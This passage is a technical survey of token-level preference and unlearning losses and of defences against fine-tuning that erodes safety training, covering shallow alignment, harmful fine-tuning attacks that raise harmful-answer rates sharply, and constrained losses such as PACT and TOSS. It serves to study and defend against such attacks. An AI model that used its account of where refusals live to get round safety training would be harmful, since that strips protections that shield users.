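A preference loss that applies the nonlinearity at each step needs a rule for matching tokens between the two texts in a pair. Some "token-level" methods avoid this by applying a single sigmoid after summing over tokens.

### TDPO: token-level terms in one sum

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, derived their method, TDPO, from a goal that applies the reward and the KL penalty at every token instead of once per response. Its loss is

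$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \sum_t (r_t^w + k_t^w) - \sum_t (r_t^l + k_t^l) \right] \right), \qquad k_t = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{<t})}{\pi(z \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $z$ runs over the whole vocabulary, so $k_t$ measures how far the model's next-token distribution at position $t$ has moved from the reference model's. If the reference model chose the next token, the average log-ratio would be $-k_t$, so $r_t + k_t$ is the actual token's log-ratio minus that average.

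TDPO still sums its per-token terms before applying a single sigmoid, so gains on other tokens can cancel a bad token, as they can in DPO.

The extra term can also hide a collapse in one token's probability. Suppose the probability of the "5" in the warfarin dose has fallen from 0.90 to 0.045, and the other tokens have gained the lost probability in proportion to their original shares. The log-ratio of "5" is −3.0, but $k_t$ at that position is about 2.5, so the token contributes only −0.5 to the sum. The gradient shrinks too. For a given sigmoid factor, DPO raises the logit of "5" in proportion to one minus its current probability, which is 0.955. With the extra term, the increase is proportional to one minus the reference model's probability, which is 0.10, so the loss does less to restore the right dose when the reference model gave it a higher probability.

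Zeng and colleagues noticed that the term encourages drift from the reference model on preferred responses. Their second version, TDPO2, blocks the gradient through $k_t^w$ and multiplies both KL terms by a constant, usually 0.5. Preferred tokens then get the same push as in DPO, while boosted tokens in rejected responses get a stronger push. For example, if the probability of a "50" has risen from 0.04 to 0.80, the push on its logit is 0.58, compared with 0.20 in DPO.

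Zeng and colleagues tested both versions with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. By their measure, alignment accuracy was 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for TDPO1 and 67.3% for TDPO2, which also produced more varied text. Token-level control can evidently help a good deal without changing the order of aggregation.

### TBPO: a comparison at every position

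Nguyen and colleagues move the nonlinearity inside the sum. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), assumes that a Bradley–Terry model applies at each position. The probability that the preferred response has the better token at position $t$ is the sigmoid of the difference between two token scores. In one variant, TBPO-Q, a token's score is the expected total reward if the model writes that token and the reference model then finishes the response.

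In DPO, the constant $Z$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. At position $t$, however, the two tokens follow different text. If one response begins "Take one 5" and the other "Take one 50", the next tokens belong to different situations, each with its own constant. The token margin has to include the difference between them:

$$m_t = r_t^w - r_t^l + \log Z(y_{<t}^w) - \log Z(y_{<t}^l)$$

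$Z$ is larger when the text so far leaves better prospects for the rest of the response. After the dose, the preferred response already has better prospects, so the correction makes the margin positive before the model changes any later token. This keeps the loss from crediting "tablet" with an advantage that came from the dose.

Computing $Z$ exactly would take far too long. TBPO-Q estimates its logarithm with a small network attached to the language model's last layer. The other variant, TBPO-A, scores tokens by their advantage over the average token at the same position, which replaces the two $Z$ terms with the KL terms $k_t^w$ and $-k_t^l$ from TDPO. With either variant, the loss is an average over positions,

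$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(m_t), \qquad T = \min(|y^w|, |y^l|)$$

where $\ell$ is a convex function and $T$ is the length of the shorter response.

### Tokens that the comparison misses or misjudges

If the loss stops at the end of the shorter response, the remaining tokens of the longer one have no term in it. Suppose the preferred answer about warfarin has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 60, with the advice to take aspirin appearing at token 50. The loss doesn't directly lower the probability of that advice. If the training text includes the marker that ends a response, the loss raises the probability of stopping at token 40. This gives some protection, but only if the model has written the same text as the preferred answer up to that point.

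Omissions have the reverse problem. If the preferred answer goes on to mention the blood test and the rejected one stops before it, the loss penalises stopping there and rewards the next token of the preferred answer. It has no term for the rest of the sentence about the blood test, whereas DPO has a term for every token in both responses.

Matching words by position is also crude. When two answers differ only in the dose, the loss compares "5" with "50" after identical text, which is the ideal comparison. But if the rejected answer has one extra word at the start, the loss compares "5" with "one" and "mg" with "50". The correction accounts for how good each prefix is, but it can't realign the words.

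A deeper problem with the label is that every term in the loss favours the preferred response's token, even at positions where the rejected response contains no error. Nguyen and colleagues argue that they do not simply copy the response's label to every token, because each comparison depends on the text before it, but that dependence does not change which token the loss favours. In their theory, the probability of preferring a whole response is the product of the preference probabilities at its positions.

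That product can be tiny even when one answer is clearly better. Suppose the two warfarin answers share their first nine tokens and differ at the tenth. Identical tokens after identical text have equal scores, so each of the first nine comparisons has a probability of 0.5. The probability of preferring the 5 mg answer is then at most $0.5^9$, or 0.2%, however dangerous 50 mg is. The probability of preferring the 50 mg answer has the same limit, so the two don't add up to one.

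The shared tokens don't harm training, because their margins are always zero. But the paper's main theorem, that minimising the loss recovers the best policy at every token, assumes that these token-level preferences exist and generate the labels. People's preferences between whole responses don't have to satisfy that assumption.

Comparing many pairs also helps a step-first loss, because the updates to a comma that appears equally often in preferred and rejected responses cancel out. The two orders give different results when a harmless token is correlated with a harmful one. Suppose each pair of answers differs in the greeting, "Hello" or "Hi", and in the dose. People choose the correct dose 95% of the time and ignore the greeting, but the answer with the correct dose happens to begin with "Hello" in 80% of pairs.

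A sum-first logistic loss fits both differences together. The dose gets a score gap of 2.9 and the greeting gets zero, because the 20% of pairs with the reverse combination show that the greeting doesn't affect people's preferences. A step-first logistic loss fits each position separately. "Hello" is in the preferred answer 77% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05$), so it gets a score gap of $\log(0.77/0.23)$, or 1.2. The prefix correction can't remove this gap, because both answers have the same empty prefix at the first word.

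Some of that credit would be deserved if a model that writes "Hello" did tend to continue with the right dose. If the correlation is an accident of the dataset, the credit is a mistake that a single sigmoid would have avoided. A loss that judges tokens separately can't explain one token's apparent merit by another's, and this should be counted among the drawbacks in the fifth premise of the safety argument.

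### How much of TBPO's gain comes from the order

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on general preference data and tested them on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. These are the averages:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
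| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |
| TBPO without the prefix correction | not tested | 68.37 |

With Llama, TBPO-A beat DPO by 4.3 points, and half of that gain disappeared when the researchers left out the prefix correction. The remaining 2.1 points might come from the order of aggregation. TBPO also changes the function, though. The paper chooses $\ell$ from a family with an adjustable constant, and at the setting used in the experiments the formula reduces to

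$$\ell(m) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left( e^{-\beta m} - \beta m - 1 \right)$$

Its slope at zero is $-\beta/2$, the same as that of the logistic loss, but the two curves differ greatly away from zero. The gradient weight is $\beta(1 + e^{-\beta m})/4$, which grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative and never falls below half its value at zero, even for large positive margins.

In the earlier example, one token had a log-ratio of −10 and 99 others had each gained 0.2. With beta at 1, the sum-first logistic loss had almost stopped correcting the bad token, with a sigmoid factor of 0.00006. Applying TBPO's function to the same sum gives a factor of 0.25, half its initial value, even though the nonlinearity still comes after the sum. So a sum-first loss stops correcting a compensated error only if its curve flattens as the sum becomes large and positive.

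If the curve never goes flat, the loss has no minimum for a pair whose label never varies, so training keeps widening margins that are already large, much as gradient ascent does in unlearning. Nguyen and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, which limits the damage.

BPO is a more useful comparison than DPO because it uses the same family of functions as TBPO but applies the function once to the whole response. TBPO without the correction scored 2.65 points higher than BPO on Llama. That gap may not come only from where the function is applied. TBPO also averages over positions and stops at the end of the shorter response, and the constant in the function may differ because the researchers took BPO's settings from its own paper.

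At the beta of 0.1 used for TBPO, the function is almost straight across most token margins. A margin of −3.0 raises a token's weight by only 17%, so the large gains on reasoning (79.2% against 74.2% for DPO on a set of school maths problems) are unlikely to come from strong pressure on a few terrible tokens. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that better early steps prevent later errors, and they give an example in which a baseline sets up a fraction problem wrongly and never recovers.

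The test closest to safety used 200 prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two language models compared each answer with the one that people had preferred in the dataset. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A won 96.0% of the comparisons, TDPO 90.5% and DPO 87.5%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rates were 98.0%, 90.3% and 86.2%. TBPO's answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its higher win rates.

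That is a clear improvement in general quality, but even the model without preference training won 86.5% or 91.5% of comparisons, depending on the judge, so the preferred answers in the dataset are evidently easy to beat. Nobody counted dangerous errors, and a judge that compares two answers overall may well prefer a good reply that contains one wrong number.

The researchers also swapped the labels on 10% of the training pairs. TBPO-A's score fell from 70.5 to 67.6, still above that of DPO trained on clean labels. They didn't train DPO on the swapped labels, so we don't know which order is less affected by label noise.

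### Diffusion-DPO: a step-first loss for convenience

A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, often a thousand. Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO to these models. People compare two finished images for the same prompt. An image's total log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its denoising steps, and each step's log-ratio depends on how well the trained model, compared with the reference model, predicts the noise in a partly noisy image.

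A sum-first loss requires every step of both images before the sigmoid can be applied, which takes far too much compute with a thousand steps. Diffusion-DPO therefore applies the rescaled step-first loss from earlier to the difference between the two images' log-ratios at each step. By Jensen's inequality, this loss is an upper bound on the sum-first loss. Because it is an average over steps, training can pick one step at random, add the matching amount of noise to both images, and compute only that step's term.

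Diffusion-DPO avoids two of TBPO's problems. Both images go through the same number of steps, and step 300 has the same amount of noise in each, so their steps pair up naturally. It also needs no prefix correction, because the prompt's constant $Z$ cancels in the total before the loss applies the nonlinearity to each step. The label still applies to the whole image, and the loss on each step is only a bound on the loss for that label.

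The same bound would work for text, but the reason for using it wouldn't apply, because a language model computes the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response in one pass, and summing them needs no extra passes. A denoising step also isn't much like a token. Each step adjusts the entire picture, so an offensive detail in one corner doesn't belong to any single step. Diffusion-DPO's success is evidence that applying the nonlinearity at each step can work with whole-output labels, but it has little bearing on catastrophic tokens.

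### TLRS-DPO: a separate penalty on outliers

*TLRS-DPO* keeps the sum-first DPO loss and adds a step-first penalty. The penalty applies only to the rejected response. It turns each log-ratio into a risk score $q_t = g(r_t)$, where $g$ is either $\max(0, r_t)$ or a smooth version of it called softplus, $\log(1 + e^{r_t})$. Tokens count as high-risk if their score reaches a threshold:

$$\tau = \operatorname{median}(q) + \kappa \cdot \operatorname{median}\big(|q_t - \operatorname{median}(q)|\big)$$

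The second median measures how widely the scores normally vary, and $\kappa$ sets how unusual a token must be. If $\Omega$ is the set of high-risk tokens, the total loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \frac{\alpha}{|\Omega|} \sum_{t \in \Omega} q_t$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ control the strength of the penalty, which increases during training so that the model can learn broad preferences first.

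The paper describes the method in two incompatible ways, saying in some places that it "penalizes" risky tokens and in others that it "down-weights" them. The formula penalizes them, because the penalty has a plus sign and training reduces it by lowering the probability of the high-risk tokens, in addition to the DPO term's effect. Down-weighting would instead make the loss correct these tokens less, which someone worried about noisy outliers might want.

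The penalty has its own gradient, so it still works when gains elsewhere offset a token's error. Suppose the preferred response has gained so much that DPO's shared sigmoid is close to zero, but "50" in the rejected response still has a log-ratio of +3.0. DPO would barely change that log-ratio, whereas the penalty would keep pushing it down. The penalty does not push a collapsed "5" in the preferred response back up.

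The choice of $g$ matters more than the paper indicates. DPO lowers the probability of most tokens in a rejected response, so more than half of the log-ratios will often be negative. With $\max(0, r_t)$, those tokens have a risk score of zero. Both medians and the threshold are then zero, so every token in the response counts as high-risk. In a 40-token response with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the penalty on "50" has a gradient weight of 0.5/40, or about 0.01. With softplus, the threshold works as intended. If "50" is the only token above it, the weight is 0.48, nearly forty times as large. For comparison, DPO's weight at the start of training is 0.05 when beta is 0.1.

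Llama Guard classified 86.8% of the trained model's answers as safe, compared with 76.2% for DPO and 82.9% for TIS-DPO. Accuracy on the school maths problems rose from 58.3% with DPO to 67.5%, so making the model safer didn't make its reasoning worse.

An ablation gives some idea of what token-level scoring contributes. On a separate safety measure, DPO scored 64.8% and the full method 73.1%. Without token-level scoring, which the paper describes as a return to averaging over the whole response, the score was 66.5%. Most of the gain therefore depended on treating tokens separately. But the paper gives no formula for the reduced version. It also lacks a control that penalises randomly chosen tokens, which would help separate the benefit of finding risky tokens from that of adding any token-level penalty.

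### Unlearning and the closest test of the order

Unlearning avoids the problem of matching tokens, because there is only one response and every token in it belongs to text that the model should forget. The main losses form a fairly clean series. They all push down the log-probability of each token in the unwanted text, with these gradient weights:

| Method | Weight on token $t$ | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
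| NPO | $2\sigma(\beta S)$ | Sum first |
| SimNPO | $\frac{2}{T}\,\sigma\big(\frac{\beta}{T} \log \pi(y)\big)$ | Average first |
| Token-wise NPO (TNPO) | $2\sigma(\beta r_t)$ | Each token |
| Weighted gradient ascent | $\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}$ | Each token |

The factor of 2 comes from multiplying the logistic loss by $2/\beta$, so NPO and TNPO both start with a weight of 1 on every token for any $\beta$.

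Fan and colleagues see NPO's uniform initial weights as a weakness. All log-ratios are zero before unlearning, so a text that the model has memorised word for word starts with the same weight as one it has barely learned. NPO then keeps increasing the distance from the reference model on texts that were already close to forgotten. SimNPO's weight doesn't depend on the reference model and is larger for texts to which the current model still assigns high probability.

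TNPO has the same limitation at the level of tokens. It initially gives a name and a comma the same weight, and the weights differ only after training has changed the tokens' probabilities. Weighted gradient ascent uses each token's current probability, so its weights already differ at the first step.

Wang and colleagues found it hard to interpret which tokens TNPO emphasised. In a sentence about an author's "illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", pieces of the prize's name got small weights while "his" got a fairly large one. They weren't sure whether this was a flaw in the method. TNPO's formula gives a token a small weight once it has lost much of its probability, so the model may already have forgotten the pieces of the name. A step-first weight measures how much correction a token still needs, judged by its log-ratio, rather than how important the token is.

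The main comparison of NPO and TNPO used different betas, but an appendix reports results for both methods at the same ten values of beta, from 0.05 to 10. After each run, the researchers mixed the new model's parameters with the original ones until the mixed model had recovered most of the original performance on the texts to retain. They then measured how much of the unwanted text the mixed model could still reproduce.

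Using the same beta isn't quite fair either, because in NPO it multiplies the sum. At a beta of 4, NPO's weight drops to 12% of its initial value once an entire response has become half as likely, so it stops very early. If every token falls by the same amount, the two methods have equal weights when NPO's beta is TNPO's divided by the number of tokens. The answers that Wang and colleagues print as examples have roughly 30 to 45 tokens. For a 40-token answer, a beta of 4 per token corresponds to 0.1 for the sum. The appendix happens to include both values:

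| Model and share of data to forget | Before | NPO, beta = 4 | NPO, beta = 0.1 | TNPO, beta = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Lower scores mean better forgetting. With beta matched for length, TNPO scored lower in five of the six settings and about the same in the sixth. The two largest differences are on Llama, where NPO left more than half of the text recoverable and TNPO left less than a third. The two methods used the same data, models and initial weights, so this is reasonably good evidence that the order of aggregation matters in unlearning.

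TNPO scored up to 0.03 lower than NPO on the texts to retain, so it traded some retention for part of its advantage. NPO's results also jump by as much as 0.1 between neighbouring values of beta, so the small differences in the table could be noise. At small betas, TNPO often did no better than NPO, as expected, because both losses then approach gradient ascent.

The results were more mixed when Wang and colleagues rephrased the text. On Llama, with 1% of the data to forget, TNPO with a beta of 4 scored 0.31, worse than the 0.21 that NPO scored with a beta of either 4 or 0.1. With 5% to forget, TNPO was again much better, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.39 and 0.41 for NPO.

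Treating tokens separately also suits forgetting, because every token in the unwanted text is a legitimate target. In a preference pair, most tokens may be harmless, so TBPO can wrongly penalise some of them.

None of these methods has an equally well-matched comparison on preference pairs. Such a comparison would involve training two models on the same pairs, with the same nonlinear function, the same token weights, and beta matched for response length. The only difference would be whether the sum comes before or after the nonlinearity. To be relevant to safety, the evaluation would also have to count single-token errors such as a wrong dose, which a win rate or an average benchmark score can easily miss.

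## Token-by-token constraints in safety fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chatbot on new data, such as maths problems or dialogues to summarise. This can weaken its safety training even when the data are harmless. To prevent that, a trainer can limit the log-ratio between each token's probability under the model being fine-tuned and its probability under the aligned model (the chatbot before this fine-tuning). If safe behaviour depends on a few tokens and the trainer knows where they are, the trainer can limit only those tokens, with little effect on how well the model learns the new task. If it depends on the whole response, the limit will also keep the model from learning much of the new task.

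### Where safety training changes a model

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., ICLR 2025) provides the best-known evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. It compares two older chatbots, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, with their base models, the versions before safety training. On harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, the KL divergence between each chatbot's next-token probabilities and its base model's was far larger at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

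The Llama chatbot began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. It had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues.

Fine-tuning can undo safety training at the first few tokens of an answer. When researchers trained the Llama chatbot on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were largest at those tokens, and the predictions there moved furthest from the aligned model's. Six updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

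Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why the changes are concentrated in early tokens. As described earlier, a token's gradient shrinks as the model becomes certain of it. Once a refusal is under way, the base model predicts the next words confidently, so those words produce little gradient. Their proof assumes near-certainty after some position, but in their measurements the average probability levelled off at roughly 0.5, where the gradient is still substantial. The effect therefore explains why early tokens change more, but not why later ones hardly change. Lyu and colleagues also found that protecting the opening is not enough, because a model can turn to harmful content later in its answer.

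The paper's argument covers both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. A step-first loss gives every token the same weight at the start of training, so it would presumably also concentrate on the opening tokens of the response.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a different explanation for reinforcement learning. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then

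$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathrm{Cov}\big( h_t,\ \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \,\big|\, y_{<t} \big) \Big]$$

If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance at that position is zero. Tokens after the harm is settled therefore get no gradient. Young measures a position's influence on harm as the average variance of $h_t$ given the earlier tokens. These variances add up to the total variance of harm. With a weak penalty on harm, the KL divergence that training produces at a position is at most proportional to that position's variance.

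Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time, and its first word determines whether it refuses. The variance is 0.25 at the first position and zero afterwards. Now suppose the model writes "50" instead of "5" in the warfarin answer with probability 0.04, and nothing else in the answer affects the harm. The variance is $0.04 \times 0.96$, or 0.038, at the dose and zero everywhere else. In both cases one token determines the harm, but it is the first token only in the refusal case.

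Other measurements fit this account fairly well. *A2D* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a response in any order, and again found the largest differences in the early decoding steps. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) writes an assessment before it gives a decision. The difference between the aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to reason about safety, and on safety prompts the difference from the base model stays high across the response. A constraint on the first five tokens would miss much of the safety behaviour in either of the last two cases.

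*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) lists tokens to which the base model still assigns higher probability than the aligned model does. Most are punctuation and formatting, and the paper concludes that safety training affects style across the whole vocabulary. This is weak evidence that safety is spread across the vocabulary, because probabilities sum to one. When refusal words become more probable, other tokens must become less probable, and common tokens have the most probability to lose.

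Training data can also extend the effect of safety training to later tokens. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chatbot on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When the first 40 tokens of an answer were already harmful, the share of harmful completions fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy, so the improvement did not come from the order of aggregation. But further fine-tuning this model on the 100 harmful examples still raised the share of harmful answers to 55.2%.

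Young proposes a penalty with a similar purpose. At every position after a harmful beginning, the loss penalizes the probability that the model's next token does not turn towards refusal. In the simplest version, a penalty of strength $\mu$ is best met by raising the log-odds of a refusal word by $\mu$. If the base model has a 1% chance of turning towards refusal, a penalty of strength 3 raises that to 17%. Because each position has its own term, a high chance of refusal at position 5 doesn't reduce the gradient at position 50.

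### A separate brake for each token

To protect the opening during fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues use a step-first loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta_t r_t}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the log-ratio of a token in the training answer, measured against the aligned model. Beta is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

As in the unlearning losses, the factor $2/\beta_t$ cancels the beta in the slope of the logistic curve, which leaves a gradient weight of

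$$w_t = 2\sigma(-\beta_t r_t)$$

When fine-tuning starts, every log-ratio is zero and every weight is 1, exactly as with the standard loss. As a token becomes more likely, its weight falls:

| Position | Beta | Weight at log-ratio 1 | At 3 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Later | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

In preference training, the flat part of the logistic curve was a problem because it could stop a loss from correcting a bad token. In safety fine-tuning, the flat part is useful because the training data may be harmful. Once a token's probability has moved far from its value under the aligned model, further training barely changes it, while the probabilities of other tokens continue to change.

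The brake slows the change in a token's log-ratio but doesn't cap it. Suppose each log-ratio moves at a speed equal to its weight. With the standard loss, a log-ratio takes 3 units of time to reach 3. With the brake, it takes 3.2 units at a beta of 0.1, 5.0 at 0.5 and 102 at 2. So the first token's log-ratio reaches 3 with little delay.

The constraint protects the first token more when a harmful answer begins with a word that the aligned model would almost never use there. Raising such a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 requires a log-ratio of 8.5, which takes about 74 units of time at a beta of 0.5, nearly nine times as long as without the constraint. Switching between two plausible words requires a much smaller log-ratio, so the constraint slows it much less. If bad data taught the model to write "50" instead of "5" in the middle of an answer, raising the probability of "50" from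 0.04 to 0.80, the weight would still be 0.85 at the end.

The paper derives the loss from a Bradley–Terry model, assuming that each training token is preferable to what the aligned model would write on average. This assumption is reasonable for a user's maths problems but false for the harmful answers that the loss is supposed to guard against. The derivation first produces $r_t$ plus a KL term like the one in TDPO. That term is never negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound, which is the loss above.

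A sum-first version would constrain the total log-ratio $S$, giving every token the weight $2\sigma(-\beta S)$. If the first token of a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 5 and each of the others has 0.15, then $S$ is 19.85, and with $\beta = 0.1$ every token's weight falls to 0.24. In the step-first version, the first token's weight is 0.15, the next four have 0.85 and the rest have 0.99. The sum-first version therefore slows useful learning on later tokens as much as it slows changes to the first, just as one suppressed token could stop learning on the others in unlearning.

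The shared constraint can also disappear when changes in different tokens cancel out. If the log-probability of each of the other 99 tokens has fallen by 0.05 instead, these losses nearly offset the first token's gain of 5, and the sum is only 0.05. All the weights are then about 1, even though the first token's probability has risen about 150-fold.

Within one response, scaling down every token's update by the same factor has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. It changes how much the model learns from the response but not how the update is divided among the tokens. This could still be useful in a mixed dataset if harmful answers raised the total log-ratio faster than harmless ones, because it would then slow learning from the harmful answers more.

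### How much the brake helped

After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the standard loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. After training on Samsum, a harmless dialogue summarisation dataset, the rates were 23.4% with the standard loss and 3.2% with the constrained loss. The task scores were nearly equal, at 51.7 and 50.1 respectively.

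The constraint reduced performance more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy was 41.7% with the standard loss and 37.4% with the constrained one. Since the model had started at 25.5%, the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement. With Gemma, the constraint did not lower GSM8K accuracy, and it cut the rate of harmful answers after training on the harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%.

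However, the constrained runs also had a warm-up, meaning that the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates. The researchers added it because the brake does nothing until the log-ratios have moved. An appendix separates the two changes for Llama-2:

| Share of harmful answers after training on | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
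| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Data teaching total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

On Samsum, almost all of the benefit came from the warm-up, so the result provides very little evidence about applying the nonlinearity at each token. Without the warm-up, the damage happened early. In a separate run of more than 600 updates, the share of harmful answers had already reached 22.1% after ten updates. The paper credits most of the safety improvement to the constraint, which is right for the harmful examples. On the obedience data, however, warm-up alone helped more than the constraint alone, and the model needed both.

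A second appendix test used the same beta at every position, again on Llama-2:

| Beta | Harmful answers after harmful examples | Samsum score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88.9% | 51.7 | 41.7% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 42.5 | 2.1% |
| Chosen by position | 4.6% | 50.1 | 37.4% |

A step-first loss with a beta of 0.1 gives almost no protection, so applying the nonlinearity before summing is not enough by itself. A beta of 0.5 at every position provides most of the protection. Hand-picking beta by position improves safety slightly more and recovers 2.6 points of maths accuracy. With a beta of 2 at every position, accuracy fell far below its value before fine-tuning, so a strong constraint does not simply preserve the original model.

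These tests compare a step-first loss with cross-entropy, for which the order makes no difference, and include no sum-first control. They therefore show that a constraint can help, but not that each token needs its own. The position-specific betas also reflect the fact that these chatbots refuse at the start of an answer, which the log-ratios don't capture. A trainer could add similar information to a sum-first loss by giving the opening tokens larger weights inside the sum, although all the tokens would still share one constraint.

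### Newer models and a list of safety tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* tested the same constrained loss and its own method, PACT, on newer models. The training data mixed 4,500 maths problems with 500 harmful examples. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, followed by maths accuracy.

| Model | Standard loss | Constrained loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
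| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% / 81.7% | 10.9% / 56.0% | 9.3% / 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5% / 75.6% | 61.3% / 77.6% | 1.0% / 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3% / 46.4% | 13.1% / 43.7% | 1.3% / 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.5% / 75.7% | 26.5% / 78.6% | 12.1% / 79.8% |

The constrained loss reduced harm on every model, but much less reliably than in the original tests. On Llama-3.1-8B most answers were still harmful. Qwen's maths accuracy ended slightly below the 56.6% it had before fine-tuning, so training on the maths problems did not improve it. Qwen also gave harmful answers to 10.9% of the requests in StrongREJECT but 80.0% of those in HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

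Longer training may be one reason. The original run on 100 harmful examples took about 50 updates, while the new runs took about 7,500 much smaller ones. This gave the slowed tokens more time to move away from the aligned model. A ten-step warm-up would also cover only 20 examples at the new batch size, compared with 640 at the old one.

PACT chooses which tokens to constrain by their identity rather than their position. It uses the 50 tokens that safety training boosted most in answers to harmful requests, including "I" and "cannot". It measures the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models over those tokens at each position, then adds the average across positions to the cross-entropy loss. This penalty is step-first, and one position's divergence can't cancel another's because KL divergence is never negative.

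To test whether these 50 safety tokens matter, the researchers changed their scores in the version of Qwen2.5-7B without safety training. Attacks on this model succeeded 33.5% of the time. Boosting the safety tokens cut that to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Boosting a few tokens is therefore enough to make the model refuse, but the test gives much weaker evidence that refusal depends on them. It also doesn't show what blocking them would do in a safety-trained model.

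Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens was not PACT's most important change either. In a test on news classification, with 10% harmful data, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell as the researchers added each component:

| Penalty | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| More weight on the most important of them | 51.5% |
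| Reference partly ignores the user's request | 10.5% |
| Less of that correction at later positions | 13.5% |

By far the largest gain came from changing the reference. When the aligned model is given a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, it becomes less confident in refusing, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to those predictions offers little protection. PACT mixes in the aligned model's predictions without the request. The loss of Qi and colleagues has the same weakness. Its later positions offer little protection partly because, after several harmful tokens, the aligned model may well continue the harmful answer too.

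### Leaving harmful tokens out of training

A trainer can also remove selected tokens from the loss while leaving them in the text. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked where fine-tuning on a mixed dataset moved a chatbot towards a deliberately unsafe model. The shift was largest at the start of an answer, but it also appeared at tokens in the middle and near the end, some of which looked innocuous. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss made the model safer but less useful.

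TOSS trains one model on harmful data and another on useful data. It scores each token by the log ratio of the probabilities the two models give it, then drops the highest-scoring 10% of tokens from the loss. Like the method for finding critical tokens in maths solutions, it compares two models that differ in the relevant respect.

GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of a model that had trained on everything. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

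| What the loss leaves out | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests | Llama-3-8B: ordinary tasks | Llama-2-7B: harmful requests | Llama-2-7B: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 65.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| Whole examples (SEAL) | 68.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| Tokens chosen by TOSS | 87.5 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |

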